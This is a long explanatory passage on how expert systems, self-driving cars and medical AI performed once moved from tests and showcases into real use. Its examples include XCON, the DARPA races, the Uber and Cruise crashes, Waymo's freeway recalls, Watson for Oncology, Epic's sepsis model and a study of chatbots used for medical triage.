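Digital let customers choose the parts of their computers individually, so most orders were unique. Technical editors had to check that each order was complete and work out where each part went. The company had tried several times to automate this with conventional programs and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built an expert system, first called R1 and later XCON. It applied rules to place the ordered parts, typically in about a thousand steps.

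McDermott (1981), in *The Formative Years*, gives an unusually frank account of moving a program from demonstration to use. In April 1979 he showed about 60 people at Digital a prototype that had some 250 rules and could handle simple orders. Nobody was convinced that it would manage complex ones, but Digital agreed to pay for more development. McDermott guessed that the program already had about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had 750 rules, because the special situations required twice as many as the basic task.

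Digital then tested XCON on the 50 most recent orders, with six experts checking the output. They found 12 mistakes. Ten were at a finer level of detail than human configurers normally worked out. McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the program after each batch of ten orders, so the test was also part of its development. The experts were extremely impressed, and people at Digital expected XCON to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon.

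XCON began regular work in January 1980, with a former technical editor checking its diagrams before technicians used them. From May to December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, and many people were disturbed by what they saw as poor performance. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, faulty input, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. If the groups were exactly equal, the first three, which were faults in XCON itself, affected about 24% of orders. In the earlier test, XCON made 12 mistakes in 50 orders, which is also 24%, or less if some orders had more than one. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that performance may not have fallen much after the test. People had expected the corrections from the test to solve more problems than they did, although 50 orders were a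 tiny sample of the possible combinations.

Another problem arose because XCON did what Digital had asked and added missing parts to incomplete orders. About 20% of orders arrived incomplete, and the factories assembled what they could while asking the customer about the rest. They could not build from a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered. McDermott and two engineers at Digital fixed this with less than a month's work by having the program configure such orders a second time without the additions.

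McDermott also admitted to some luck. The project almost began with Digital's PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many supported components as the VAX-11/780 that he chose. He thought that Digital would probably never have adopted XCON if the project had started with the PDP-11.

The investment eventually paid off. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and was saving an estimated $25 million a year. It is unclear whether that estimate allows for maintenance, which was considerable. Polit (1984), in *R1 And Beyond*, recalls that Digital's engineers needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, to take over maintaining the system. By then XCON had about 1,000 rules, and later 2,500. Wright (1993) cites estimates of as many as 6,000 and calls maintenance the system's most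 serious drawback. Digital estimated that 40–50% of the product knowledge in the rules changed every year. The company eventually developed a new rule language to make XCON's successor easier to change.

### What other companies bought

XCON's influence spread well beyond Digital. Polit, who worked there, says the company suddenly gained a reputation as a leader in AI. Around 1982, publicity about XCON and several academic systems, along with Japan's plans for a new generation of computers, led other American corporations to take up expert systems. The Pentagon's research agency also made them central to its Strategic Computing programme. The computer scientist Brian Gaines remembers that more than 7,500 people attended the main international AI conference in 1985, which had "the atmosphere of a rock concert".

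The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, an exhibit text from 1985–86, put the number of expert systems in industry at several hundred. Visitors could try programs that advised on wine or bargained over a box of strawberries. These programs were good illustrations of how rules work, but a company could learn little from them about maintaining a system whose subject changed every month.

XCON was also weaker evidence for other projects than its fame suggested. Digital had an expensive bottleneck and written descriptions of its products, and its staff could check a configuration before anyone built it. A company that wanted a program to approve loans might have none of these. In Britain, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that the business systems in operation were relatively simple in form and scope. They saw this as a possible strength, because modest examples could correct executives'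 misconceptions about the technology.

### How long the systems lasted

T. Grandon Gill (1995), in *Early Expert Systems*, followed up an important group of commercial systems from a catalogue compiled in 1987. He located them through a telephone survey and collected detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, companies abandoned most of the systems or let them fall into disuse, while about a third continued to thrive. Gill also noted that the market was about a tenth of the $4 billion once forecast.

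His analysis suggested that the abandoned systems had generally met their technical and economic targets. They seemed to have been abandoned mainly because users did not accept them, their developers left, nobody managed the change from development to maintenance, or the organization's priorities changed.

Gill's follow-up is better evidence of whether expert systems lasted than published accounts, which are more favorable. People are more likely to publish a success than a failure, and an article written when a system is new cannot show whether anyone still uses it five years later. These limits apply to *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, which found records of 440 systems in use, some of which had cut tasks from days to minutes. Responses to a later survey of British organizations, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, indicated very little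 use of the technology, often in routine roles.

### Which failures came from the change of domain?

Gill's findings are evidence against the simplest explanation, that expert systems worked in the laboratory and then gave bad answers in business, but they cannot rule it out for the whole industry. A catalogue of commercial applications leaves out projects that collapsed before anyone considered them applications, and those projects are the most likely to have failed technically. A telephone survey also depends on what people remember, or are willing to say, about a project their company dropped.

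Nobody knows whether MYCIN's advice would have been as good on the wards. The obstacle its builders expected was still a difference between domains, because it involved the users and their working conditions. The blinded study did not have doctors waiting at a terminal, so it could not measure whether they would wait. ONCOCIN's use in a working clinic makes the builders' explanation more plausible, although ONCOCIN also handled a different medical task.

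XCON had more direct trouble with new cases. The factories sent it orders unlike any it had handled before and needed it to handle incomplete orders differently. Digital could tolerate discovering these problems in use because people checked the diagrams and a mistake usually meant correcting a rule or a component description. The same error rate in antibiotic prescriptions would have been much harder to accept.

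Staff departures and changing priorities can end a project even when its program still works well, and a company could not have predicted them by testing the program on more cases. A company considering an expert system in 1985 needed to know who would maintain it as well as how accurate it was.

Upkeep belongs partly to both groups. It costs money and needs trained staff, but it is necessary because the domain keeps changing. New antibiotics changed MYCIN's domain, and new products changed XCON's. Each correction can also break something that used to work. *The Problem of Evaluation* recommends keeping a library of old cases and running them again after every change. This can show that a new rule has spoiled an old answer, but the library also needs new cases to test how the program handles a drug or disk drive introduced since the last update.

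## How did self-driving showcases lead to services on public roads?

Digital's staff could check XCON's diagrams before anyone built a computer from them. Often only a person ready at the wheel can catch a self-driving car's mistake in time, and the early showcases on public roads relied on one. By the mid-1990s, experimental cars were making journeys of thousands of kilometres in which people took over for only a few per cent of the distance. But the general public could not hail a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat until 2020, when Waymo, Google's sister company, opened its service in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

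### Motorways in the 1990s

European car manufacturers initially doubted that a computer with cameras could drive. Dickmanns (2021), in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, recalls that senior managers accepted automated driving as a goal of PROMETHEUS, a large European research programme, only in 1991, after demonstrations on a Fiat test site near Turin. Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, had made the problem manageable by starting with motorways. He wanted roads that were visually simple but useful from the beginning. The Autobahn has standardized curves and no pedestrians, cyclists, crossroads or traffic lights.

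For the programme's final demonstration in autumn 1994, his group and Daimler-Benz took guests along a three-lane motorway near Paris in two Mercedes saloons. The cars travelled in ordinary traffic at up to 130 km/h. They kept their lane, followed other vehicles and changed lanes, although a safety driver had to check the road and set the indicator before each lane change. The cars drove themselves for well over 1,000 km, but could do this only in favourable light and surroundings.

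A year later one of the cars, VaMP, drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark. It covered more than 1,600 km automatically, about 95% of the distance attempted, and its longest unbroken stretch was about 160 km. *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, the group's own summary, lists some of the work left to the safety driver. The driver triggered more than 400 lane changes because the cameras did not cover the road behind, and also had to watch for distant obstacles when the car reached 180 km/h.

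Many of the interruptions came at roadworks, where German road crews lay yellow lines that override the white ones. VaMP's black-and-white cameras could not distinguish the two, and the system switched itself off. Restarting it would have led to the same failure, so the driver took over until the roadworks ended.

In July 1995, two Carnegie Mellon researchers traveled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan called NavLab 5. It steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or 98%, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!* mentions in brackets that the researchers worked the throttle and brake. They also had to steer on new asphalt without lane markings, and sometimes in shadows or low sun.

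The researchers thought fully automated driving was 10 to 20 years away. Twenty years later, a car built by the supplier Delphi drove 3,400 miles across the US and steered itself 99% of the time. *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* (Durbin, 2015) reported that its drivers took over in very tricky situations such as construction zones.

### What a high percentage leaves out

The 98% and 99% figures, twenty years apart, measure different things, so the small gap between them doesn't show that progress was slow. NavLab 5's figure covers only steering, while VaMP's also covers speed, though a person approved its lane changes. Neither percentage can be compared with the performance of a driverless taxi.

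Even a percentage that covered the whole driving task would be a poor measure of safety, because it counts distance and a crash takes only a moment. Suppose a car needs a person's help once every 1,000 miles, for 100 yards each time. It drives itself more than 99.99% of the way, but needs help 500 times in half a million miles. American police record roughly one crash for every half a million miles driven. If only one in a hundred of those interventions prevented a crash, the car on its own would crash about five times as often as people do.

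People also take over where driving is hardest, so a high percentage of autonomous driving mostly reflects performance on easier roads. The 5% of VaMP's journey that a person drove included roadworks the car could not handle. Another thousand kilometres of open motorway would have raised its percentage without improving its ability to drive through roadworks.

NavLab's researchers chose a first product that required much less reliability than a self-driving vehicle, because a person would still be steering if it made a mistake. They founded a company to sell a version of their steering program that warned drivers of commercial vehicles when they drifted out of their lane.

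### The DARPA races

Congress had set the US armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had funded the Autonomous Land Vehicle in the 1980s, offered prizes to speed up development. On 13 March 2004, fifteen vehicles attempted a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert, and the best covered about 7 miles. In the second race, on 8 October 2005, five of 23 vehicles completed the 132-mile course, four within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's Stanley won, averaging 19 mph.

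These vehicles drove with nobody on board, but DARPA had simplified the task. DARPA (2006) told Congress that it had closed the area to the teams, given them the route two hours before the start and set speeds between 10 and 40 mph for each section. A crew with a remote emergency stop followed every vehicle. Under the rules, the vehicles were also guaranteed to meet no moving obstacles, according to *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009).

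DARPA had chosen the finalists partly on a 2.5-mile qualifying course with features like those of the desert route, and found that the teams that did best there also did well in the race. The course was therefore a good way to rank teams but a poor guide to whether a vehicle could finish the race, since 18 of the 23 finalists did not. Mojavaton, the first vehicle to try the qualifying course, completed it but covered only 23 miles of the desert route.

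A DARPA report concluded that the race had shown "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at militarily useful speeds and distances. That conclusion is fair if it means that some vehicles could do so on one suitable route. The report also said that driving safely in all environments, including close to people in cities, remained a challenge.

The Urban Challenge of November 2007 took place on the streets of a disused air force base in California. Eleven vehicles had to drive about 52 miles at up to 30 mph, sharing the roads with one another and fifty human-driven cars. Six finished, three of them with some human help. Boss, from a team led by Carnegie Mellon, won. DARPA describes the result as proof to the world that autonomous urban driving was possible.

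Urmson and colleagues, who built Boss, were more careful, noting that the course had no pedestrians, traffic lights, aggressive drivers or heavy traffic jams, and that nobody yet knew how to validate such complex systems. Boss twice made a needless U-turn because software faults made it detect a blockage in an empty lane. Its recovery program found another route, but the team called the bugs "subtle but potentially lethal".

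The races led to a driverless taxi service, Waymo, mainly through their people and equipment. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, started Google's self-driving project in 2009, and Chris Urmson joined it from Boss's team. Google turned the project into Waymo in 2016. One team had built a spinning laser scanner for the 2005 race, and although its vehicle covered only 26 miles, the scanner developed into Boss's main sensor. Urmson and colleagues had also begun adapting their software for Caterpillar's mining trucks, which work on private sites where the owner can control who else is on the road.

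### Tesla, Uber and Cruise

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a car driving through Californian streets and parking itself. An opening caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and the car was driving itself. Tesla also announced at the time that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving.

In 2022, during a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified about how the company made the video. Reuters reported his testimony in January 2023. Tesla had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, a feature that customers' cars lacked. Drivers had intervened during practice runs, and a test car had hit a fence in the company's car park while trying to park without a driver. Elluswamy said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build into the system, rather than what customers could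 buy in 2016. Viewers could not have known this from the caption. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, almost nine years after the video, and at first put an employee in the front passenger seat.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a person at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she was crossing the car's path. Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

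When the software finally detected the danger, it delayed its response for a second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent needless braking. The operator was supposed to cover such gaps but had been watching a television programme on a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. The company had cut its test crews from two people to one a few months earlier and had no adequate safeguard against operators growing bored. Uber still relied on a safety driver, but without the conditions that had made this work for the guests in Dickmanns's cars, where at least two people were always on duty during tests.

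Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went further and removed the driver. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. The Cruise car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor bump, but the software applied that rule while a person was trapped under the car.

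California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere, including in cities where nothing similar had occurred. The cars in those cities used the same software, so the evidence from San Francisco counted against them too. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

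### How Waymo moved between cities

Waymo expanded slowly at first. It opened its service in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020, but not to everyone in San Francisco until June 2024. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo operated in 15 American cities by November 2026, and describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads.

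Waymo's permits in California depend on its operational design domain. On 21 November 2025, the DMV added San Diego, Sacramento and other areas to that domain. Apart from the map, the description of the domain was the same as the one the DMV had approved in March 2025, according to Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), so on paper Waymo was moving the same system into more territory.

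Waymo was still using human supervisors in San Diego the following summer, however. In July, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymo Will Soon Go Fully Autonomous In Four More Cities* that the company would remove them in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. On 14 August, the California Public Utilities Commission approved a revised passenger safety plan covering the larger area and a new type of vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). In early September, Waymo began letting in people from its waiting lists in San Diego, Tampa and Denver (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). By 14 October, anyone in San Diego or Tampa could hail a car, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

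Denver also gets snow, unlike Phoenix. Waymo had tested its cars in wintry places such as Michigan and Buffalo, New York, years before it carried passengers in Colorado.

California's rules require some testing in the target domain. A version the California DMV (2025) proposed would require a manufacturer to drive 50,000 automated miles on public roads, with a safety driver and throughout the intended operational design domain, before applying for its first deployment permit. That distance is long enough to find faults that occur every few hundred miles but far too short to estimate crash rates, since an average driver would have only about a one in ten chance of a police-recorded crash over 50,000 miles.

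### Waymo's crash comparisons

Waymo's best evidence of safety comes from its deployments. In 2025, Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano and his colleagues published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without anyone at the wheel, up to January of that year. They built a benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and traffic volumes in the same areas, excluding freeways, adjusting for unreported injuries, and giving more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drove most. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

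The comparison is much more informative than a percentage of automated miles because it measures harm directly. But Waymo employees carried it out, and the human figures include drunk drivers and old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed the problem with the human figures by comparing Waymo's injury claims over 25.3 million miles with those for recent cars that have modern safety features. Waymo's cars still had about 90% fewer injury claims.

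Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon, has objected that Waymo had not driven far enough to show that it prevents deaths. This is true of the 2025 study, which covered 56.7 million miles. Americans suffer about one road death for every 80 million miles driven, so less than one death would be expected over that distance with average driving. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, drew less favourable conclusions from earlier Californian crash reports. Those reports include very minor bumps, which human drivers often do not report, so the comparison is biased against Waymo.

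The bigger problem for transfer is that the study pools cities. Most of the miles came from Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, while Austin, the fourth city, contributed few. The result is good evidence that Waymo's cars were safer than the benchmark where they had driven most, but it cannot show how they performed in their first months in Tampa or Denver, which were not in the data.

Conditions can also change in a city where the cars already drive. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymos stopped in the road while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. The cars could handle a single broken light, but the company had not prepared its support staff for so many requests at once.

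### Freeways and roadworks

Dickmanns began with motorways because they looked simple, but Waymo did not offer the public motorway rides until five years after its first driverless rides on city streets. A motorway's layout may be easier for a computer, but higher speeds make mistakes more dangerous, and a car cannot safely stop in its lane while it works out what to do. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). KGO-TV's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix* reports that the company cited its experience, "comprehensive testing" and work with safety officials.

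Waymo later extended freeway driving to Miami and Austin, bringing it to five of the company's 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). But some cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, and Waymo issued a recall, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. On 11 November 2026, one day short of a year after the launch, the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and Paoletto reports that the DMV described such incursions as recurring despite earlier corrections. Another car had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

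Nobody was hurt in the construction incidents, and Waymo suspended freeway driving across the country. It then filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy in late November. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had updated the software to address this by 6 November (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

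VaMP had also failed at roadworks in 1995, and a human had to drive Delphi's car through them in 2015. Waymo's cars have far better sensors, so the technical fault is unlikely to be the same. In all three cases, road crews had replaced the usual rules with temporary ones, and driving on open road provides little training in detecting that change.

School buses also create temporary rules, since drivers must stop when a bus shows flashing red lights. Waymo changed its software in late 2025 after its cars passed stopped buses, but most of the violations under investigation happened after the company said it had installed the fix. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, is now examining whether the fix worked, Claims Journal reports. The agency and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near a school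 in Santa Monica.

### How much carried over

Waymo could not have launched in so many cities in 2026 if it had needed to develop a new driving system for each. Its cars' ability to recognize cyclists, judge gaps in traffic and obey signals evidently carried over well enough to make the later launches much quicker than the move from Phoenix to San Francisco. Experience with regulators and more money probably helped too, so the speed of the launches is only indirect evidence of how well the driving transferred.

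The company still repeated supervised driving in new cities before it removed the human supervisors. Its record is therefore weaker evidence for skipping that stage, since the good results afterwards may be partly due to problems that local testing found and engineers fixed. To tell how much the testing contributed, readers would need a published list of what supervisors caught in each city and how often. Crash comparisons don't include this information because they begin after the supervisors have left.

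Moving from streets to freeways caused more visible trouble than many of the moves between cities. Waymo already operated in the San Francisco area when its cars drove into the closure near Burlingame. A new type of road in a known city can differ more from the original domain than similar streets a thousand miles away do. California's regulator made the same distinction when it restricted Waymo's freeway driving but let its service on city streets continue.

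## What happened when medical AI moved from tests to patients?

A supervisor in a Waymo can often see the car's mistake within seconds, but a doctor who follows bad advice from a program may not find out for months, and may never learn how the patient would have done on a different treatment. Errors can therefore stay hidden in a hospital unless somebody sets up a comparison. IBM sold its Watson cancer adviser to hospitals on five continents without running a clinical trial. In Sweden, researchers randomized more than 100,000 women to find out whether AI could safely take over part of breast screening.

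### Watson and *Jeopardy!*

IBM built Watson to play the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's greatest champions. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600, according to Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson*. About 15 million people watched, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*.

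According to *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), a machine would have to answer about 70% of the clues, each in three seconds or less, and get more than 80% of those right to compete with champions. Most clues required a fact about a person, place or thing. Watson searched its stored texts for possible answers, scored the evidence for each by many methods, and combined the scores into a confidence level. If its confidence in the best answer fell below a threshold, it did not press the buzzer, because a wrong answer cost money. IBM and the producers agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound or that the host had to explain.

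IBM had good evidence that Watson was accurate at *Jeopardy!* Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledged that a few games prove little, since luck and betting affect the score. But according to Gianchandani (2011), in *Watson's Lead Developer*, the team also regularly ran the whole system on thousands of test cases, and by late 2010 it was consistently playing at the level of winning contestants.

Watson's best-known mistake was answering "Toronto" to a final question about American cities. Its confidence in that answer was only 14%, with Chicago next at 11%. It would not have answered an ordinary clue with confidence that low, but the rules require an answer to the final one. Cancer doctors are often in the same position, because a patient needs a decision even when the evidence for every option is weak.

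IBM announced its plans for health care the day after the final broadcast. It intended to work with the speech-recognition company Nuance to let doctors ask Watson about a patient's diagnosis, and it said a product could be ready in as little as 18 months.

A quiz clue contains everything a player needs, but the facts about a cancer patient may be scattered through years of notes full of abbreviations and errors. The quiz's producers also knew the right answers, whereas specialists often disagree about treatment, especially after the first one has failed. Reading more papers may not settle the disagreement. David Howard, a health policy professor at Emory University quoted by Dark Daily, argued that cancer doctors have too little information rather than too much, because only a handful of published articles report high-quality randomized trials.

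IBM's researchers did adapt the technology to patients' cases. Barborak, Buchanan and colleagues described WatsonPaths, which broke a written case into separate facts, asked Watson smaller questions and combined the answers. On practice questions for medical exams, it was significantly more accurate than several simpler methods. However, as in MYCIN's blinded study, someone had already summarized each patient's case.

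### The MD Anderson project

In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM on an AI adviser for cancer doctors. Lynda Chin, who led the project, described its troubles in *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT that appeared in Scientific American. Teaching a machine to read a patient's record was "a lot harder than anyone thought" and took her team countless hours. They also had to work out how to test the adviser's safety and fit it into the working day. They still lacked enough data to discover which patients respond to which treatments, and Chin thought even 10,000 lung cancer patients would be too few.

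According to a Forbes article quoted by Best Practice AI, MD Anderson's project with IBM moved from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer, and planned pilots at two other hospitals never took place. Nobody updated the AI adviser to work with MD Anderson's latest record system, so it could not use current patients' data, according to OPEN MINDS's *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*. The hospital had spent $62.1 million by the time it abandoned the project. An audit found that it had bypassed the university's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017).

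IBM said that the adviser agreed with experts 90% of the time and that MD Anderson could probably have deployed it. The audit examined contracts and spending rather than medical advice, so it does not contradict this. As with MYCIN, the project ended before anyone learned how good the advice would be in ordinary care.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's other main partner was Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK) in New York, which agreed in 2012 to train Watson for Oncology, a product for other hospitals. When a user entered a patient's details, the program listed treatments in green (recommended), orange (alternatives) and red (not recommended), along with relevant articles. It found many of the articles by searching published literature, but the recommendations came from MSK's doctors, who had specified how to treat patients with particular characteristics.

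The *Jeopardy!* win was therefore weak evidence for the hospital product, because Watson had found its own answers in text on the show, while people supplied the product's answers. Somewhat like Georgetown's translation demonstration, the show had helped create interest in a system that worked differently.

One or two doctors trained the program for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases about patients they had invented. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, according to the internal IBM presentations described in STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). Meanwhile, IBM executives were telling customers that the advice was based on data from real patients.

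MSK invented cases because standards of care change quickly, and the historical records the project had started with showed how doctors used to treat people. Invented cases can include the newest treatments, but they can't show whether patients did well on those treatments, and they contain only the complications their writers thought of.

Hospitals elsewhere also had different drugs, budgets and habits. In an unpublished Danish study, Watson's recommendations matched those of the hospital's doctors about 33% of the time, and the hospital decided not to buy it. The systematic review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* covers 26 studies from Asia and the United States in which agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement was generally lower for older patients, for advanced disease, and where the recommended treatments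 were hard to get.

High agreement with doctors would not have shown that Watson improved care, since a program that always agrees with them adds little except speed. When a program disagrees, it may be right. To find out whether it is, researchers would have to follow the patients or set up a blinded comparison like MYCIN's.

In the internal presentations from June and July 2017, Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, reported that IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding.

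Norden also wrote that IBM had designed its agreement studies in a way that made negative findings unlikely. He warned that a rigorous study could be embarrassing at best and might seriously damage the business. In public, he had dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial first, asking whether anyone had ever done a randomized trial of parachutes.

MSK said it believed the bevacizumab recommendation was part of IBM's system testing and that no real patient had received it. IBM called the account "not an accurate or timely representation" (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). It said it had released 11 software updates in the past year, and that its oncology and genomics products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. The documents did not mention harm to any patient.

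MSK's reply is reasonable for that example, since tests are supposed to find such errors before they reach a patient. But it does not address the complaints from customers, who were already paying for the product. A doctor at one Florida hospital told IBM that the hospital could not use Watson for most cases. IBM sold its Watson Health business to an investment firm in 2022.

### The same program in another hospital

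After STAT's report, Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* advised hospitals to ask vendors for results on the hospital's own data, under realistic conditions, before fully committing. Researchers who ran such checks on other medical programs found large performance gaps, with different causes.

John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. It scored 0.931 for ranking patients by risk, where guessing scores 0.5, on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH's, so a network could do well by learning to tell the hospitals apart. Ranking patients by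 hospital alone would have scored 0.861. Networks could identify the source of an X-ray almost perfectly, perhaps using the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

Later tests often found a similar drop. Alice Yu, Bahram Mohajer and John Eng (2022) reviewed 86 image-reading algorithms and found that 81% did worse on data from outside the dataset used to develop them. About a quarter of the 86 dropped by at least 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1. A hospital cannot rely on regulatory clearance to rule out such a drop, since American regulators can clear a device because it resembles one already on sale.

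In another case, much of the problem came from how the developers defined success. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, provided hundreds of hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 when Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It raised an alarm for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only about one alarm in eight was correct.

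Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. A different alarm threshold would have changed the number of missed patients and false alarms, but not the 0.63, which measures how well the model ranks patients regardless of the threshold.

A later Michigan study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) suggests how the model could look better than it was. The model scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from a patient's whole stay, including those made after treatment had begun. When they counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, it scored 0.53, barely better than guessing. Much of its accuracy apparently came from signs that doctors already suspected an infection. Epic had by then revised the model, changing the definition of sepsis and recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients.

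Google built a program to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. In tests Google published in 2016, the program could find more than 96% of the cases that needed referral from stored photographs. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) then watched nurses use it at 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, it could not grade 21% of 1,838 photographs, because many clinics could not darken a room properly and the pictures came out dim or blurred. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. The original procedure sent patients with unusable photographs to a specialist, and some nurses discouraged people from taking part because they might have to travel unnecessarily.

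The 96% and the 21% measure different things, so the clinics' experience does not show that the program got worse at recognizing the disease. Google changed the procedure so that a specialist looked at unusable photographs before anyone had to travel. In a later study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, published in 2022, the program found 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for retina specialists. The program still read good photographs well in the clinics, but the clinics needed other changes before patients could benefit.

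### Chatbots and their users

Language models began passing medical exams in late 2022. Google's Med-PaLM scored about 67% on MedQA, a benchmark of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, which has a pass mark of roughly 60%. Its successor scored 86.5% a few months later, and the best scores are now close to perfect.

Someone who feels ill has to decide which facts to mention, whereas an exam question supplies the important ones. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much this difference matters in a randomized study published in 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling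 an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming conditions.

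The models failed to mention any relevant condition in 27% to 34% of the conversations, often because people had left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. People then failed to pick out the good suggestions. Only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and people's final lists were only slightly more accurate. The models' advice could also depend on small differences in wording. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

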